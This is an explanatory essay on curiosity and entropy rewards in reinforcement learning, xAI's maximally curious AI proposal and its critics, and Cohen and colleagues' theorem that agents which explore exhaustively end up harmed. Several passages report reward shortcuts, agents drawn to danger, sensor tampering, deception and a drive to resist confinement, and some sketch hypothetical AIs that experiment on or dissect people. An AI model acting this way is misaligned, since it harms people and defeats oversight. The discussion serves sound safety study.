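Other researchers have trained language models to have less entropy and found that they reasoned better. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) were the first to study this in the later stages of a model's training, according to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025). *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward, without giving the model correct answers or checking the ones it produces. The reward is higher when the model is more certain of the tokens in its answer, so training makes confident answers more likely.

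This training improved scores on five benchmarks in mathematics and science, across several model families and sizes. Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look, because a few models designed for mathematics followed instructions so badly that they scored near zero before the training. But models that already followed instructions well also improved.

The method relies on a link between confidence and accuracy, which was strongest for the last few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. If training makes it always choose its most likely answer, its accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. If it starts with the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 70% of the time, the same training reduces its accuracy to zero. Minimising entropy can therefore bring out what a model mostly knows already,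 but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, it learns to give that answer every time.

A model could also take a shortcut and earn the full reward by giving the same memorised reply to every question, much as the prediction-seeking agent could end up with a blank screen. Even in less extreme cases, *Revisiting Entropy* found that models with a more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy.

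Entropy helps when the model still has to find methods that work and a checker can detect when it has found one. Once the right answer is the model's most likely output, more randomness mostly produces errors. These results therefore do not support a general rule that more entropy means more learning.

What the model is uncertain about also matters. Choosing at random between "so" and "therefore" raises token entropy without testing a new idea. *Flexible Entropy Control* cites experiments in which training only on high-entropy tokens was more efficient than training on all tokens, especially for large models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses a separate measure, semantic entropy, which tracks variety in what the answers mean. It trains models first on questions with low semantic entropy, then on those with more.

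### Even coverage of states

An agent that acts randomly may still not get anywhere, like the robot in the cupboard. A reward for state entropy addresses this by measuring where the agent goes. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, studied an agent with no task that maximizes

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with a discount for later steps.

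Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies. In each round it does the following:

- estimate how much time the current collection spends in each state;
- give each state a temporary reward, which is higher the less often the agent visits it;
- find a policy that does well on these rewards, and add it to the collection with a small weight.

Apart from a constant, the temporary reward is −log d(s). If the robot in the eight-room house spends half its time in the kitchen and splits the rest equally among the other rooms, the reward is 1 bit in the kitchen and 3.8 bits in each other room. The next policy will therefore avoid the kitchen, which makes the total coverage more even.

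The agent picks one policy from the collection at the start and sticks to it. Changing policies at every step could ruin the coverage. For example, a robot in a long corridor that randomly chooses left or right at each step will mostly stay near the middle, whereas one that picks a direction and keeps going will reach an end.

Hazan and colleagues prove that the algorithm can get as close as desired to the maximum, given good methods for planning and estimating visits. For objectives that change smoothly, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite at a state the agent never visits. Correcting for this makes the number of rounds grow with the number of states. For the eight-room house, their formula gives about 1.7 million rounds to come within 0.1 units (0.14 bits) of the maximum. This is a worst-case guarantee,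 so an agent may need far fewer in practice.

An agent that sees through a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice, so counting visits to each state does not work. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) instead estimates entropy from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours among the other states the agent has visited. If even the nearest neighbours are far away, the agent has rarely seen that part of the environment.

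The behavior of an agent that maximizes entropy depends on how the designer represents states and measures the distance between them. Two frames of television static may differ in half their pixels, while photographs of a room before and after someone falls may differ in only a few, so a distance based on pixels would give the static more weight. Even with a perfect representation, maximizing entropy means spending as much time in dangerous states as in safe ones, as far as the environment allows.

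The algorithm can also pursue a target distribution instead of an even one. A designer could steer the agent away from known dangers by giving them little weight in the target. But the designer would have to identify those dangers in advance, and one attraction of an intrinsic reward was avoiding such work.

### Curiosity as prediction error

A third reward pays the agent for its mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues calculate it as

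rᵢ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a list of numbers (features) that summarises what the agent sees after acting, and φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the agent's prediction of that list. The reward is the squared difference between the two, scaled by η. As the agent gains experience, it predicts familiar situations better and gets less reward from them, so it has a reason to seek unfamiliar ones.

Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict learned features instead of pixels. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels might watch leaves move in a breeze indefinitely, because it would never get the details right. To learn the features, they trained one network to infer the agent's action from the features before and after it. Features unrelated to the agent's actions don't help with this task, so training should filter out the leaves. A second network predicts the next features from the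 current ones and the action, and its error is the reward. Both networks keep learning while the policy learns to find larger errors.

An agent with curiosity as its only reward got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Another learned to walk along the corridors of a three-dimensional maze instead of bumping into the walls.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the approach in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. The agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned as Pathak and colleagues had proposed, and in 70% when the features came from a network with untrained, random weights. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on more parallel copies of the game discovered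 11 levels. When two curiosity-trained agents played each other in *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the software malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues suspect that the agent succeeds largely because designers arrange games so that players meet new things as they make progress, which means that finding novelty also earns points. In games where novelty and points don't coincide, or where the agent explores badly, the agent can do worse than acting at random, as in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

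### Why the agent stops at the television

Burda and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal in long runs.

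The television remains rewarding however well the agent understands it. Suppose a lamp shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. A new corridor may produce a larger error at first, but that error disappears as the agent learns the layout, while the lamp keeps giving a reward of 0.25. If the reward is surprise instead of squared error, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next. A trained agent can therefore get stuck on a source of noise, as the ideal entropy-seeker does with its coin-flip button.

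The filter that removes the leaves does not help here. Because the agent changes the channel itself, the picture contains evidence about which action it took, so training can lead the network to keep the picture among the features. The agent can control when the picture changes but not what comes next, so it can keep producing surprise.

Burda and colleagues point out that an environment without real randomness can have the same effect as a noisy television if the agent's model is too simple or part of the relevant information is hidden.

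### Remedies for noise

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. They fix a neural network f at random values and train a second network f̂ to imitate its output. The reward is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the observation the agent has just received. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar observations and improves with practice. The agent no longer has to guess which channel comes next, only what the fixed network does with the picture already on the screen. After enough examples of each channel, the error should be small.

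The researchers compared an agent given this bonus with one given a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. Both agents also received the game's score, and a third agent received only the score. The table shows the three agents' average final scores in four of the games.

| Game | Random network distillation | Error in predicting next observation | Score only | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
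| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment sometimes made the game repeat the agent's previous action, so near the doorway the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it through. The doorway therefore kept producing prediction errors, and so rewards, as a noisy television would.

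Random network distillation avoided that trap, but it did not solve long-term exploration. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors. Opening nearer doors immediately earns a reward, so the agent rarely tried saving the keys.

Random network distillation also only partly solves the problem of noise. A television with ten channels becomes familiar, but static can produce a new picture every time, so the reward fades only if the imitating network generalises from earlier static to later static. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared the method with SGCRL in a maze with one noisy room. SGCRL trains an agent to reach a goal and has no separate novelty bonus. The noise lowered the success rate by about 11% with random network distillation and 8% with SGCRL. The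 agent with the bonus also spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent.

The same test shows that state coverage can be misleading. Counting the different noise values, the maze had 371 possible states. The agent with random network distillation visited 91% of them and the SGCRL agent 36%. The random network distillation agent would therefore score higher on coverage, although much of what it explored was uninformative.

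Another remedy rewards learning progress, the reduction in prediction error after new experience. The lamp's error is 0.25 both before and after practice, so its reward is zero, whereas a corridor remains rewarding as long as the agent's predictions are improving. This reward comes closer to information gain. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale.

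Ensemble disagreement trains several networks on the same prediction from different starting points, and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. In a new corridor, the predictions will probably differ. After enough practice with the lamp, the networks should all predict 0.5, and the reward disappears even though every prediction is wrong. The method requires training several networks instead of one, and it only works if they converge on the same prediction instead of fitting the noise.

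An agent can also estimate how much of its prediction error is unavoidable and subtract that from the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in a grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent with a plain prediction-error reward visited far fewer states because of the noise, but an agent that estimated the noise was hardly affected. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) reports a similar contrast in small mazes with blocks that changed colour at random. The agent that coped better with the noise was curious about the hidden state of its environment instead of its raw observations.

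These remedies work to different degrees, but they were tested in small mazes, grid worlds and games. In a larger environment, an agent may need a great deal of experience to distinguish between random noise and a complicated pattern it cannot predict yet.

### Danger and damage

In these experiments, a reward for novelty sometimes led the agent into danger. After collecting the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained with random network distillation often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or went in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely experienced such states because they are hard to reach alive, which would make them novel.

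The curious agents in the 54 environments generally avoided dying because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they already knew well. This reason does not carry over to the real world. If death had led somewhere new, the same reward would have encouraged it. For random network distillation, the researchers let the curiosity reward continue after a game over, reasoning that a player loses only the time needed to get back. They did not do the same for the game's score, because an agent could then collect some points near the start, kill itself and repeat, a shortcut much like the boat's.

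A curiosity reward can also encourage an agent to break things. In *Breakout*, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Burda and colleagues explain that each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which makes the agent more curious. The game awards points for breaking bricks, so the behaviour looks like skill. Outside the game, the same preference would give an agent a reason to disturb an orderly system, because the result is harder to predict.

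When the agents behaved carefully, it was because of the task reward. The engineers training the four-legged robot to walk had to add penalties for tilting too far and for stretching its front legs under its body, since both often made it fall. In a navigation test by Eysenbach and Levine, a maximum-entropy agent acted less randomly near areas with a large penalty and more randomly once it had passed them. An entropy bonus is therefore compatible with caution, as long as the task reward penalizes the danger.

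The researchers measured scores, walking, coverage and correct answers. None of these experiments tested how an agent would treat people its exploration could hurt, or whether it would tamper with its sensors if it could. The agents did use the channel-changing action, which comes closest to a delusion box because it let them produce novelty for themselves.

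## The proposal to build a maximally curious AI

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed to protect humanity by building an AI that is as curious as possible. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would spare people because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Curiosity would give such an AI a reason to study people, but a much weaker reason to look after them or to keep many of them alive. Exploration is also risky. A theorem shows that, under one assumption, an agent that explores thoroughly enough to guarantee good long-run results ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

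### What Musk and his company have said

Musk presented the plan in a live audio discussion on Twitter about his new company, xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He said that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. According to NBC San Diego, he also said that he would pause work on advanced AI if he could, but this didn't seem realistic to him.

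Three days after the talk, Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He quotes Musk's two reasons for not programming morality into an AI directly: somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and the AI might flip into the opposite of what its designers intended. Internet writers call this flip the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi.

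The company's official statements have since emphasised truth. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) said it develops models "to help us all to better understand the universe". xAI (2026) described its mission as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", a phrase that doesn't mention curiosity. The company now also calls itself SpaceXAI, and its *Understand the Universe* describes its chatbot, Grok, as designed "to maximize truth and objectivity". In a 2026 stock-market filing, SpaceX defined truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

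Musk himself still talks about curiosity. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes.

Curiosity and truth-seeking can lead to different behaviour. xAI's summary of the 2023 discussion, reposted in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, refers to minimising the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. An agent can reduce this error by learning, but also by making the world simpler, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker ends up in front of a blank screen. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies this to Musk's own example, the question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

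An AI that cares about truth could also have almost any other goal. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape, which may excuse the physicists but doesn't show that seeking the truth makes anyone humane. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes a similar objection to the company's 2025 framework, which used an honesty test called MASK. MASK measures whether a model lies when instructed to support a particular conclusion, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. The framework's limit of 50% dishonest answers was lax even as a standard of honesty. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

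### More interesting than what?

For Musk's conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

- Training can give an AI the goal of understanding the universe.
- People interest this AI more than anything it could put in their place.
- The AI studies people in a way that leaves them alive and well.
- Its interest in people lasts.

Musk supports the claim that people are interesting by comparing Earth with Mars, which he likes but finds "kind of boring". But an AI that maximizes something will compare people with every alternative it can create, as well as with lifeless planets. Patel objects that people may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Alexander suggests that after studying human beings for a thousand years, the AI might prefer intelligent lizard-people.

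Musk's reply to Patel is the best defence of this step. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only slightly more robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI with access to the rest would indeed gain little by taking Earth's share. It also couldn't rerun human history once everyone was dead.

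However, Musk assumes that the extra robots would all be identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds, and Mowshowitz asks why it wouldn't make AIs that differ from each other. A maximizer would take even a small gain, so needing few resources protects people only if the AI can still learn more from them than from the best other use of those resources.

Even then, the AI might not need many people. Cohen and colleagues calculate how much an agent expects to learn from repeatedly trying an option with an unknown success rate. After n trials, the expected information from one more is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the agent learns about a hundredth as much from the thousandth trial as from the tenth. People vary in far more ways than a single success rate, but studying them would probably also bring diminishing returns, so a sample might provide most of the information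 that eight billion people could.

Patel raised a similar worry, pointing out that people try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would tell it to expand human consciousness. This instruction adds concern for people as a separate goal, although the original argument was that curiosity would be enough.

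### Experiments, simulations and boredom

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them.

Curiosity can give an AI a reason to interfere with people or to leave them alone, depending on what it wants to learn. An AI that wants to know how humanity would develop on its own has a reason not to interfere, and Musk's wish to see how humanity evolves fits this case. But an AI could answer many other questions better by interfering. Suppose it notices that people who live alone fall ill more often, and it considers two explanations equally likely: isolation causes the illness, or a hidden trait makes people both solitary and sickly. If both explanations predict the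 same records, watching people for longer yields 0 bits of information about which is right. Forcing a randomly chosen group to live alone could yield nearly 1 bit. An AI rewarded for information gain would prefer the experiment unless something else in its objective counted against it.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents partly answers this, because an ideal agent learns nothing from a simulation it wrote itself and needs real people to find out where its model is wrong. But a real computer does learn by working out the consequences of its model, and it might need only a few real people to check the results.

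Alexander expects the AI's interest to fade as well. He gives the example of scientists who raised colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Musk could answer that human civilization keeps changing, so there will always be something new to see. Whether that answer works depends on the reward formula. If the AI is rewarded for information gain, the reward would eventually run out, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. A reward for unpredictability might never run out, but people would then have to compete with random noise for the AI's attention.

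Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have such a "superstimulus", something that would bore people but scores higher than people do. The television that distracted Burda and colleagues' agents in a maze is a small-scale example.

### Could training produce a curious AI?

Alexander also doubts that developers could create a maximally curious AI even if they wanted to. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In his example, a trained AI discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It appears curious, but its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children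 because children would complicate matters.

Alexander acknowledges that every AI company faces this problem. In the Patel interview, Musk said that his plan was not certain to work, but that trying was better than not trying. He wants to test AI against reality, because a rocket with a design error blows up no matter what its designer claims. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk's other proposal addresses deception more directly. He wants to develop "debuggers" that trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive to its origin inside the model, and said that xAI was working on them.

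Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas someone who built an AI to be curious from the start would have no such control. Musk told Patel that people will not control AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values matter most. If he is right about control, being able to tell an AI to stop is less useful than Alexander thinks. But developers would then be unable to correct a badly chosen goal, so the difficulty of instilling the right one would matter more.

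Alexander's second practical argument is that obedient AI is useful for office work now, so developers can find and fix its faults before it becomes superintelligent. He wasn't sure how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. xAI has since partly answered this objection by offering Grok as a helpful assistant. But developers may learn little from a helpful assistant about how an AI would behave if curiosity were its main goal.

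Alexander sees little evidence that the Waluigi effect is common, and he argues that curiosity would not prevent it. If the effect were real, a maximally curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to people. He still shares Musk's discomfort with programming one culture's morality into an AI, and he considers understanding the universe an admirable goal as long as it isn't "the whole alignment strategy".

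### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

The theorem comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, in which Cohen and colleagues study agents that seek ordinary rewards and explore in order to earn more. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on:

V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, rₜ is the reward at step t, γₜ is its weight, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by Γₜ keeps V between 0 and 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step from t onwards.

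Let V* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V* − V → 0

with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over time tend to zero. Both definitions judge the agent from where it stands, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better there.

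The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, which states that no matter what the agent does, its value in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent may receive a perfect reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a point where its rewards stay near-perfect.

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step by doing safe work, and has pulled a certain lever five times without receiving any reward. A second possible world is identical until the sixth pull, after which every reward is 1. The agent can't tell from its experience which world it is in. If it never pulls the lever again, its value in the second world stays at 0.6 forever when it could be 1. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in every computable world, including the second one, so it must pull the lever a sixth time. The same argument applies to every later pull. The agent could stop and still be asymptotically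 optimal only if it were already getting nearly perfect rewards, which the No Heaven Assumption rules out.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every plan that a computer could carry out. It does so infinitely often, for any number of steps, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited attempts, the chance of survival falls to zero. The agent can avoid this only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Under the theorem, every conceivable event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once there is no recurring, recognisable situation in which some plan would cause it with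 at least a fixed probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that this would mean a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world. They compare the agent's situation to that of patients in a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen gives them a way to harm themselves.

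The event can be the agent's destruction or anything else defined in terms of the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards, such as a record showing that a bystander has died. An agent covered by the theorem would eventually cause such an event or lose the ability to cause it.

### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to agents that stop exploring, such as AIXI. In Cohen and colleagues' example, an agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 or a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward. Trying it at the first step has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and again gets nothing. The probability that the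 action will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Trying again has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the safe action from then on. It may miss a permanent reward of 1, but Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable.

One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle by jumping.

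The theorem also describes what happens over an infinite lifetime and sets no deadline, so an agent that runs for a million steps may never reach the dangerous experiment. It doesn't cover an agent that rules out some possible worlds from the start, for example because its designers have built in the knowledge that people can't fly. And because it concerns reward-seeking agents, it doesn't directly cover an AI whose only goal is to understand the universe. It does show that thorough exploration can be fatal even when an agent explores only to gain reward.

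### Letting a mentor explore

Researchers have tried to make exploration safer by penalising risk in the objective, letting the agent explore in a simulation, or restricting it to actions it can probably undo. They have also had the agent copy an expert or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues proposed an idealised agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, who could be a human.

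At each step, Mentee either chooses the action that seems best given its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring to the mentor is a weighted average over periods of different lengths. A period of m steps contributes

min(1, ηG/m)

where G is the information Mentee expects to gain about its environment and its mentor during that period, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it eventually has little left to learn from the mentor, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would, provided it gives little weight to the very distant future. It may earn more.

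They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

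Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that the exploration is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise wrongly and destroy itself. They note that a mentor who could recognise every dangerous action would do better to veto those actions and otherwise leave the agent free. But in a complex environment, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

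## Causal entropic forces and the drive to keep futures open

An agent that tries every available action will eventually take one it cannot undo. An agent that maximises path entropy, the variety of future trajectories open from its present state, has a reason to avoid such actions, because getting trapped or dying closes off most of those trajectories. In 2013, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed path entropy as a basis for intelligent behaviour. Researchers in Barcelona have since developed a related objective with firmer mathematical foundations.

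Simulated agents with these objectives balance poles, fetch food and evade predators without any task reward. However, much of their behavior depends on the dynamics, time horizon and fatal states the designer chooses. An agent that keeps its futures open also has a reason to resist confinement, as Wissner-Gross pointed out.

### How path entropy becomes a force

A stretched polymer chain pulls itself back together because it has far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and calculate it as temperature times the rate at which entropy changes with position. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) applies the same formula to future paths instead of present arrangements.

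They consider every path that a system could follow from its present state x(0) over the next τ seconds, where τ is the horizon. The entropy of these paths is

S_c = −k_B Σ Pr(path | x(0)) ln Pr(path | x(0))

Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into physical units. Otherwise this is the usual entropy formula, with whole paths as the outcomes. (The original has an integral in place of the sum, because the paths form a continuum.) The force is

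F = T_c ∇S_c

The gradient ∇S_c gives the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. T_c, the "causal path temperature", scales the force. The system therefore moves towards states with more varied possible futures.

The force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, if the horizon shrinks to zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic and so have only one possible path. In the simulations, there are alternative paths because a heat bath pushes the system randomly at short intervals. Path entropy therefore measures what might happen to a system, which can differ from what the system could bring about on purpose.

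For systems of this kind, Wissner-Gross and Freer derive a form that is easier to estimate:

F = −(2T_c/T_r) Σ f(0) Pr ln Pr

Here f(0) is the first random push on a path, Pr is the path's probability, and T_r is the temperature of the heat bath. A program can approximate the sum by sampling:

- simulate many random futures of length τ from the present state;
- record the first push in each one and estimate how varied the paths are that follow from it;
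- average the pushes, with more weight for those that open up more varied paths;
- apply the resulting force for a moment, then start again from the new state.

Suppose a particle is equally likely to be pushed left or right. The push to the right leads to eight paths, each with a probability of 1/16, and the push to the left leads to four, each with a probability of 1/8. In bits, the push to the right has a weight of 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2 and the push to the left has a weight of 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 1.5, so the net force is to the right.

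### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box towards the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls overall and so leaves the most room for varied paths.

The second simulation had a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, whose movement swung the pole up and kept it upright. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, an upright pole is easy to swing to any other angle, so this position keeps the most futures available. They add that balancing a pole on a moving cart is a standard model for walking on two legs.

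The third was a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal and a small disc for the food, which was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. A second small disc, the tool, lay outside. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, where it hit the food and released it. The large disc could then push the food around.

The last simulation imitated an experiment in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope together. Two discs in separate compartments each moved under its own causal entropic force. A string connected two handles, one in each compartment, and pulling it could bring an object within reach. The discs lined up, pushed down on the handles at the same time and retrieved the object.

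Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the last two results as, to their knowledge, the first time a simple physical process had completed such tests. They suggest that causal entropic forces might provide a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behaviour. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross went further and called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He said his software, Entropica, determined its own objective.

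The experimenters still had to choose settings for each system. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's internal dynamics and the horizon was long enough. For the cart, this meant enough energy to lift the pole and a horizon longer than the pole's natural half-swing. In the rope puzzle, they set the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They also placed the discs unevenly, so that success required coordinated timing.

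### Does the formula produce a force at all?

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that the definition cannot explain these results. If a system's next state depends only on its present state and chance, its path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the individual steps. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise. In the four simulations the noise is the same everywhere, so path entropy is the same from every starting point, and its gradient and the force are both zero.

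Whether the walls of the box make a difference depends on what happens when the particle hits one. Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells tosses a fair coin before each step to choose left or right. If the walker stays put whenever it would step into an end wall, every toss still has two possible results, and three tosses give 3 bits of path entropy from any cell. If leaving the corridor ends the walk, three tosses still give 3 bits from the middle cell. From an end cell, however, half of all walks stop after one toss, so the total falls to 2 bits, and this difference creates a pull towards the middle that is absent when the walker stays put at the walls.

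Kappen acknowledges that absorbing walls could have this effect, but points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions, in which the particle bounces off. Each bounce produces a mirror image of the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so the wall doesn't reduce the variety of paths.

Path entropy becomes infinite as the time steps shrink towards zero, so taking that limit doesn't fix the definition. A relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system, would stay finite and could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference system. Kappen's argument also fails if part of the system is hidden. A hidden part might explain the results for the tool and rope puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. Kappen disputes that the stated formula explains the simulated objects' motion, but not that they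 moved as reported.

### Toy problems and large claims

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known criticism in their 2013 New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, which called the physics "make-believe". A gas particle in a real box is equally likely to be anywhere, and no physical law makes an unaided cart balance a pole.

The science writer Philip Ball defended this part of the work in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), replying that physicists often learn something by asking how a system would behave under a different rule. Another answer is to read the principle as a statement about an observer's knowledge. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats all of an agent's available future paths as equally probable to predict its next move. If turning left at a junction leads to three exits and turning right leads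 to one, the observer expects the agent to turn left 75% of the time. The dispute about real physics matters little for AI, because a programmer can make an agent follow the rule whether or not particles do.

Marcus and Davis's second objection, that Wissner-Gross had picked cases that suited the theory, is harder to answer. They argued that he had arranged the tool puzzle so that the large disc would have the most options once it could touch the food. Real intelligence often gives up options for something better. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting forever to keep its choice open, and people deliberately limit their options when they marry. Marcus and Davis also saw no general method for applying the theory to real data, or for making sure that the system's goals matched the programmer's.

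Ball shared some of these doubts after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, also called Entropica. He found the video "rather over the top". According to the video, for example, the software could earn money trading stocks, but Ball could not tell whether it had made real money or had only done well in a simple simulation. Davis told him that physicists might value a short equation that produces something like intelligence, but AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about simplicity.

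### An AI that seeks control

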